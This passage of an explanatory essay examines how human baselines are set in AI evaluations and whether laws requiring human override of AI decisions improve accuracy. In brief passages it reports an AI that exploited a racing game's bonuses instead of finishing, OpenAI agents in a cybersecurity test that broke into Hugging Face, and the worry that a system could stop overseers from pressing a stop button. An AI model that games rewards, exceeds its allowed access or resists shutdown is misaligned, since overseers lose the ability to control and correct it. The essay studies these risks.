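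The trick images are known as adversarial examples. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other adversarial examples look meaningless to people but still get a confident label from a network. Buckner points out that the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say that a picture looks like nothing in particular. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gave people a list too, and the participants could predict the network's choices with high accuracy.

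That result explains the meaningless pictures better than it explains the panda, which people still see as a panda. For cases like the panda, Buckner relies on research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks trained only on adversarial examples could classify ordinary photographs well. So the patterns that fool a network may be real features that people can't see. A network that uses them isn't necessarily stupid, though it is still dangerous if someone can make it misread a stop sign.

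As for opacity, people can explain their decisions, but they often make the explanations up. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose an option and the experimenter secretly gives them a different one. Most then give reasons for choosing it, often without noticing the switch. A person's explanation may be easier to follow than a network's activity but no more accurate about what caused the decision.

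The standard example of exploiting loopholes is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner's human example comes from the game Fallout 4, in which players have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few points. Observers blame the game's designers rather than concluding that the players lack common sense, and Buckner thinks they should judge the program the same way.

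He also warns against tests of "real" or "genuine" intelligence, because critics can redefine these words whenever a machine passes. Some critics had argued that networks don't really learn because they can't give formal proofs of what they have learned, a standard that would also rule out children learning to walk.

Buckner shows that critics who compared AI with humans often had little evidence for their claims about human performance. But he doesn't measure how far anyone overrates that performance, and he leaves out language and causal reasoning. Most of the critics' complaints concern how networks learn or reach their answers rather than how accurate they are. Introspection might link anthropofabulation to self-enhancement, since people who take their own reasons at face value may assume that other people's are just as sound. But Buckner gives no evidence that the critics overrated themselves.

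### Training the people but not the models

A comparison can favour humans even when the human score is accurate. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside clauses. In "the dogs that the boy near the gates likes are asleep", for example, "are" has to agree with "dogs", despite the nouns in between. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

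Andrew Lampinen re-examined this result in 2023, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. The people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts to match the help people had received, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

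The comparison favoured people because they had practised and the models hadn't, not because the researchers had overestimated anyone's grammar. The researchers probably overlooked this because explaining a task to participants is so normal in psychology that it doesn't feel like help. A comparison can also favour the model, as when a researcher tries fifty prompts and reports the best, an option no participant had.

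Millière and Rathkopf call the underlying mistake auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when the failure may have another cause. For example, models often do better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when researchers ask them which sentence is better, because the question also requires a judgment about grammar. Too little computing time can also cause failure. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can write out its reasoning first, just as a student may need pen and paper for a sum.

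This explanation could be used to excuse every failure, but researchers can often check it by removing the suspected obstacle, as Lampinen did. Some cases remain disputed. Language models can solve puzzles that ask how one string of letters relates to another, but they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without extra software. People also have to count, but they find this easy and can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

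The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how people judge models that pass a test. It means treating any difference from the human method as proof that the model isn't really competent. They agree that a model that had only memorised sums wouldn't be able to add, because it would fail on new ones. But a model with a general method can add, even if no person does it that way.

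One objection is that human thought is the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to turning features of human thought into requirements, because that settles by definition a question that should be tested by experiment. The dispute doesn't matter for many practical decisions. A hospital choosing between an AI system and a radiologist needs to know which misses fewer tumours, and it can learn that by comparing the AI's score with a fair human score, whether or not the AI reads scans as a radiologist does.

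### Who takes the test

People can fail tests for reasons other than lack of ability, such as boredom, haste or bad instructions. A human baseline therefore depends on whom researchers recruit and how they treat them.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, came with two human scores. Online crowdworkers got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers put expert accuracy at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. They estimated that figure from the scores of top exam candidates where they had them, and guessed where they didn't. A model that scored 60% would have looked far better or far worse than humans, depending on which score it was compared with.

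The crowdworkers' score probably reflects effort as well as knowledge. Someone who earns a fixed amount per question has little reason to spend ten minutes on a problem in professional law. Paying for correct answers would help, but the workers would still lack legal training. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends that researchers specify which human population they are comparing a model with, because psychologists have relied too much on educated people from rich Western countries.

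In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a baseline for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (roughly an American high-school diploma), giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each of ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, they would then report the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

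Matching the median person is a modest standard for any one ability, but a demanding one for all ten together. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the real share would be larger, but still far below half. An AI that met the standard for all ten would be more consistently capable than most people in the sample.

The choice of questions also affects how humans compare with AI. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that vary in difficulty for people, including some that are easy for people but hard for AI. A test with only that last kind of task would make humans look superior, while a test of problems that experts had failed to solve would make them look inferior.

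### The best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a much higher standard. It tests how well an AI model designs experiments in AI research and interprets the results. The researchers recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

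Taking the best attempt raises the baseline even if all the experts come from the same population. Suppose that two experts' scores, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher score is their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The first part averages $\mu$. The gap's average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the second part averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. The table extends this to larger groups. Its figures are for an invented test on which experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10.

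| Experts who attempt the task | Standard deviations above the mean | Average baseline | Chance that another such expert beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 | 1 in 11 |

A model that scores 64 beats the average expert on this test but not the better of two. If the researchers could afford eight more experts, the model would look even worse against the best of the ten, though neither the model nor the profession had changed. The top score rises with more experts partly because of luck, since the top scorer has often had a good day and would do worse on a second attempt.

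Burnell and colleagues considered a similar standard, the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. One exceptional recruit can raise it considerably. TasteVal averaged three experts per task, but if some tasks had two and others four, the standard was stricter on some tasks than on others.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to get good work from their experts by paying each one to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review before starting. The experts and the AI models then worked under the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours in total. Both groups described the experiments they wanted, and a separate AI model wrote the code, so programming skill didn't affect the result.

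The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, still beat the experts, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its result was averaged over repeated runs and compared with the experts' best attempt, so its lead over a typical expert would probably be larger. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a ratio of about 1.7, but its interval included 1, which would be a tie.

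Other rules worked against the experts. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, although many researchers now do so in their normal work. The ban makes sense for a comparison between humans and AI, but it means the baseline doesn't show what researchers can do with AI. The 120-hour time limit may also have disadvantaged the experts. If the hours ran day and night, the experts had five days and had to sleep for part of them.

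The scoring method affects how fast AI seems to be overtaking people, even with the same experts and the same runs. Measured by computing needed, the best models' standing relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but it has doubled only every 14.6 months when measured by final score.

### Doctors with and without their books

In medicine, rules about which tools physicians may use have made human performance look worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

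An earlier version of the study used a weaker human baseline. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported that physicians diagnosed 20% of the journal's cases correctly, while MAI-DxO got 85.5% right at its most accurate setting. The 21 physicians, all generalists, had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that these are core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 physicians are too few to support broad conclusions.

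The journal had published the cases, so there was reason to ban search engines, which might have turned up the answers. But the ban also took away help that doctors normally have. The 2026 study allows an estimate of the effect. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (Park, 2026), the physicians' accuracy was 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. References therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, a bit less than a quarter.

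News coverage reflected both numbers. Park's article describes the AI as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which uses the 22%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the 36%.

Even when physicians could use books, the comparison differed from hospital practice. Park reports a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. In the 2025 version, the AI worked somewhat like a team, with a single language model playing five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoed expensive tests. This setup explains little of the AI's lead, because OpenAI's o3 language model was right in 78.6% of cases without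 it.

The difficulty of the cases had a larger effect. The journal publishes cases that make good puzzles for doctors, so doctors are bound to score low on a test built from them. On more typical emergency cases, physicians scored 11 points higher than they had using references on the journal's cases, and the AI scored three points lower. The AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still large.

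The grading seems to have been fair. Nori and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same. Physicians checked 112 of these decisions, half of them about human diagnoses, and disagreed with five. They thought the grading was too strict in four of those five.

The 2025 comparison understated what doctors can do, and the 2026 one probably still understates what a hospital can do. But help from specialists and colleagues could not plausibly close a 47-point gap on the hard cases. The simulation doesn't show how the system would do with real patients, who may forget symptoms or describe them badly. Microsoft has begun a clinical study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test this.

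### Baselines that nobody measured

Some tests rate AI by how long the tasks it can complete take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on 148 of 169 tasks and estimated the time for the other 21.

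An inflated view of humans could enter a test directly through estimates of how long tasks take people. If a researcher overrates human speed and guesses that an eight-hour task takes four hours, a model that completes it will seem half as capable as it is. Estimates can just as easily be too long. Measured times can also be inaccurate. METR counted only successful attempts, so if the slowest people gave up, the average time was too short.

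A human baseline depends heavily on who is chosen to set it. Contractors hired by METR to fix problems in its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The contractors were skilled programmers but had to learn the code first. The same task could therefore count as one hour or as most of a working day, depending on whether AI is compared with a long-standing employee or a new one.

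People's impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong. In another METR trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%).

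The programmers overrated what AI would do for them, as the people who used a chatbot for simple sums did. They thought they had worked faster than they had, but self-enhancement is not needed to explain this, because outside experts made the same mistake about work that wasn't their own. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

METR's later results suggest that the slowdown didn't last. In February 2026, it reported a second experiment, in which programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those tasks probably included the ones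 on which AI helped most.

Other human baselines will have this problem too. A fair comparison needs people who work without AI and do their best. In programming, such people are becoming hard to find, and those who agree to take part may be unusual.

### Describing the baseline

Readers can allow for a weak baseline if they know about it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, complain that AI companies' reports may describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. They propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a company should describe who the participants were, how it recruited and motivated them, what they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison.

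The standard covers only reporting, so a company could satisfy it by disclosing a poor baseline. The disclosure would still be useful, because the consequences of setting a baseline too high or too low depend on the test. If researchers want to know whether an AI system is good enough to diagnose patients, a high human baseline is the cautious choice. If they want to know whether it could help build a weapon, a high baseline makes the system look less dangerous than it is.

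### Self-enhancement or convenience?

Several of these baselines are too low, whereas self-enhancement should have made most of them too high. The physicians in Microsoft's 2025 test worked without books, MMLU's crowdworkers had little reason to try, and the bar exam percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 compared it with a group made up largely of people who had failed the exam before. Companies that sell AI have an interest in weak human baselines, but nothing in these cases proves that they chose them for that reason.

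Cost explains a lot about how human baselines are set. Building the 405 questions in SciPredict, a test in which AI models and scientists predict the results of real experiments, took $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours per question. Experts who take such a test must also be paid, and they are scarce, so human baselines often rest on a few dozen people, or on eight in the case of the radiology exam. Crowdworkers are cheap and available by the thousand, and guessing the human score costs nothing.

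Deliberately high baselines also seem to be set for practical reasons. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to forecast when AI will speed up AI research, so the relevant comparison is with someone good at that research. They described paying for the experts' preparation as a way to strengthen the baseline, which makes a win by the AI harder to dismiss. Regulators who compare self-driving cars with a careful and competent driver also have reasons that don't depend on how they rate their own driving.

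Self-enhancement can have more influence when researchers assume a human baseline instead of measuring it. Buckner's critics didn't test whether people know the causes of their own decisions, and a researcher who guesses how long a task should take may well be thinking of their own best day. Self-enhancement could plausibly influence both, but the evidence is thin, and one result points the other way. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a separate group of experts answered the questions and rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, similar to the models' 14% to 26%. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts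 had a good sense of which questions they could answer, although they could still have overestimated their overall score.

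## What override rules assume and what overrides do

The scientists who answered SciPredict's questions had a good idea of which ones they would get right. Laws that let a person override an AI system depend on a similar skill. A person who is worse than the system overall can still improve its decisions if they step in mainly when it is wrong. On average, the judges and hiring managers in the studies didn't do this, although some of the judges did.

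### What European law requires

An override requirement is a rule that a person must be able to reject, change or stop an AI system's decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets one for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or assist courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it in a particular case, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. They must also have a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely, and be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

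The company that supplies the system has to design it so that all this is possible, and the organisation that uses it chooses the overseers. Article 14 doesn't specify how often they should override the system or require anyone to show that their overrides improve decisions.

It also doesn't apply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that received final approval from member states' governments that June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines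 for the technical standards companies would use to show they comply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

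*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) discusses whether Article 22 is a ban that organisations must obey without being asked or a right that people have to invoke. The EU's Court of Justice treated it as a ban in 2023.

The two articles let different people start a review. An overseer under Article 14 works for the organisation that uses the system and can step in at any time. Under Article 22, the person affected can ask for a human review, and they often have information about their case that the system lacks.

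### An assumption that few lawmakers tested

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that the policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do this effectively. He reads the evidence as showing that they mostly can't.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm even when the overseer does nothing. They make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a human is supposed to catch the faults, and easier to blame that human when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who similarly worries that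 too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

### When an override helps

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer reverses 100 of them. If 30 of those were errors, the reviewer has fixed 30 decisions and made 70 correct ones wrong, so errors rise from 80 to 120.

With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong decision always makes it right and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. Let $E$ be the number of AI errors, $k$ the number of decisions the reviewer reverses and $p$ the share of those that were errors. Then:

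$$E_{\text{after}} = E - kp + k(1-p) = E + k(1-2p)$$

Overrides reduce errors only if $p$ is more than one half, that is, if the human is right more often than the AI when they disagree. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Decisions reversed | Errors fixed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Reverses decisions at random | 100 | 8 | 92 | 164 |
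| Notices some errors | 100 | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| Steps in only when very sure | 20 | 15 | 5 | 70 |

The reviewer who notices some errors has some skill. They reversed 37.5% of the AI's wrong decisions and only 7.6% of its right ones, so they were about five times as likely to overrule it when it was wrong. But there were 11.5 times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so they needed to be more than 11.5 times as likely to correct more errors than they introduced. If the AI improved and made only 20 errors, they would need to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

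This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If each error the reviewer fixed would have sent an innocent person to jail, and each one they added only delayed a hearing, 30 fixes could easily outweigh 70 new mistakes.

A reviewer who wants only to reduce errors should override the AI when they think it is probably wrong. If they judge that probability correctly, at least half of their reversals will be right in the long run. So a reviewer whose reversals are mostly wrong has either misjudged the probability or wanted something other than accuracy. As with ignored advice, the record alone can't show whether a reviewer who misjudged it overrated themselves or underrated the AI.

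### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges were free to disagree and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

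By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. This gives a standard for scoring their decisions, but nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's schedule, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, so what people did after lenient judges released them suggests what those detained by strict judges would have done. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient.

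The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These results depend heavily on the near-random assignment of judges. If Angelova and colleagues had assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But they got similar results with several estimation methods, and when they analysed missed court dates, new arrests and new violent offences separately.

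A court can't easily restrict overrides to its best judges. The best judges had similar politics to the others and about as many years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the top 10%.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar problem at 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

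Half the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the companies cared a lot about how long people stayed. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or roughly a week less for a typical worker. Where the companies recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, so they weren't accepting shorter stays in exchange for better workers.

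A manager who makes many exceptions might just have had weak green applicants that month. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such refusals should have been less common. The companies didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so the result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would provide.

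In *Who's better at making hiring decisions*, a 2015 news report, Hoffman attributed the managers' poor record to overconfidence, saying that people usually overestimate what they can learn about an applicant. That is a reasonable guess, but the study concludes only that the managers were biased or mistaken. Neither the bail study nor the hiring study measured how accurate the judges or managers thought they were. A manager who hires a friend's cousin, or a judge who fears a bad headline, could produce the same record without overestimating their own judgment.

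### Experiments with a human in the loop

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American school students had ranked in a maths test. For each set of students, participants chose between a statistical model's predictions and another person's. They knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the chosen predictions as they were, and the others could change them.

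People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its prediction, and the option to override raised this by seven percentage points. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that this option made people more willing to use an algorithm. It also made people more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but the predictions were slightly worse as a result, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

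The difference is small, and a lawmaker might accept it to get people to use a good system. The results for large errors are more worrying. People adjusted 64% of the better predictions but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they did adjust one of the worst, they moved it less (9.6 percentiles, against 11.3). An overseer meant to act as an emergency brake should adjust the worst predictions more often and by a larger amount.

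The participants had little chance of doing so, because they saw only the nine facts about each student that the model had used. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, nothing on the screen would have shown it. Yet participants changed 63% of the predictions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes such interference to a need to contribute, which is similar to a preference for control.

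Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did worse than the better one when the task was to make a decision, and had better results when the task was to create something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

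| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) sums up two findings in the heading "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". People who could identify birds could also tell when the AI had misidentified one, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell when to trust the AI.

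The people judging reviews still did far better with the AI than without it. Whether an override requirement lowers accuracy therefore depends on what would happen without the requirement. It would lower accuracy by four points if the AI would otherwise decide alone and get 73% right, but raise it by 14 points if nobody would otherwise dare to use the AI.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern still holds, there should now be more tasks where people worsen the AI's results and fewer where they improve them. More recent work gives no reason to expect otherwise. Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about two working papers on why people and AI together often do no better than either alone.

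In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which Moehring wrote with Nikhil Agarwal and Alexander Wolitzky, people checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and the researchers estimated that this was mainly because they overrated their own knowledge, rather than because they underrated the AI. This finding supports the thesis, at least for fact-checking, with a kind of evidence that the court and hiring records can't provide. The researchers also found that it worked best to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases, along with its prediction.

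### What a person can add

People can improve on an algorithm when they know something it doesn't. Angelova and colleagues found that the best bail judges used the algorithm's inputs much as their colleagues did, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the best judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after someone in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

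So extra information helped the judges who could tell what was relevant and hurt the others. Most judges had little time to gather any. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

One of the best examples of people catching a machine's mistakes comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they couldn't see what the right score would have been and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, the workers had heard from the caller and could look at the family's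 records.

Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of departures from medical guidelines. In 2021, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in the patients' circumstances. In 2022, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Doctors may depart from guidelines because they know when one doesn't fit, or because they mistakenly think they know.

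### When people don't override enough

Automation bias leads to the opposite failure, in which the reviewer lets the machine's errors through. A reviewer who accepts everything adds no errors, so an AI with 80 errors stays at 80, but harm results when an organisation relies on the reviewer to catch errors. For example, officials working alone might make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a new AI 150. The agency adopts the AI anyway, expecting the officials to catch half its errors and add none. If they accept everything, the agency ends up with 150 errors, 50 more than before it bought the system.

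*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated court cases, in which participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. When the AI was wrong, participants' own judgments became less accurate, particularly if they saw its answer before forming their own. Asking reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer might therefore help, though it loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

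People can also follow a machine for reasons other than trust. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may face less blame if that person commits a crime.

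People can overrule a machine too often and also trust it too much. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed most of the predictions they saw, but when they made a change, they adjusted the model's predictions by less than they adjusted another person's. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would fix one of these problems but worsen the other.

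The AI Act tries to address automation bias by making overseers aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this puts too much responsibility on the supplier and overlooks causes in the system's design and conditions of use. A clerk with two minutes per case will probably accept most of what the screen shows, even if they know about automation bias.

### Three reasons to let a person override

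So far, we have judged overrides only by their accuracy. Lawmakers have two other reasons to require human override, and neither depends on the human being the better judge.

Legitimacy is one reason to have a person decide. People may accept a decision more readily, and with good reason, if they can put their case to someone who can change it and has to answer for the result. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity, on the idea that nobody should be the mere object of a machine's decision. Someone who believes this can accept every number in the bail study and still want a judge to decide.

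But legitimacy requires the person to do something. An official who approves 400 decisions an hour doesn't hear anyone's case and can't explain any of the results. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, and questions the assumption that it preserves accountability. If something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to examine.

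Legitimacy can also conflict with accuracy. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the reviewer who notices some errors still adds 40 errors overall, and the 70 people whose correct decisions were reversed may not feel that this respected their dignity. A right to contest decisions reduces the conflict because the reviewer then gets the cases where somebody thinks the system was wrong. Some people will contest correct decisions they dislike, but others will have new facts, such as proof that a debt belonged to someone with the same name.

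The other reason is to stop a system whose aims or behaviour people don't trust. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In July that year, as METR later described, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person who wanted to stop them didn't need to be better at cybersecurity than they were.

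Someone with a stop button can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. Let $C$ be the cost of stopping a system that was behaving properly and $B$ the harm that stopping a dangerous one would prevent. If $p$ is the chance that the system is dangerous, stopping it is worthwhile when:

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a needless stop costs as much as a necessary one saves, the chance that the stop is necessary has to be above one half, which is also the condition for correcting yes/no decisions. If a needless stop costs €1,000 and a necessary one prevents €1 million of damage, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough. The calculation changes if stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car in the fast lane. This is presumably why Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state".

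A good record also counts for less when people don't trust a system's aims. A year of sorting job applications well is evidence that an AI system will go on doing so, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it had a chance to achieve its aims in another way. A stop button guards against this only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system can't prevent them from pressing it. Automation bias is also a danger, because an overseer who has watched a system behave well for a year may no longer be paying attention.

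### Did lawmakers overrate human judgment?

If lawmakers overrated themselves and people in general, they might have written override rules because they believed an official would usually be right to overrule a machine. There is little direct evidence of this. Green found that policymakers often appeal to values such as dignity but rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms. That is consistent with an inflated view of human judgment, but equally with a belief that human judgment matters whether or not it is accurate, or with the ordinary habit of writing laws without checking the research.

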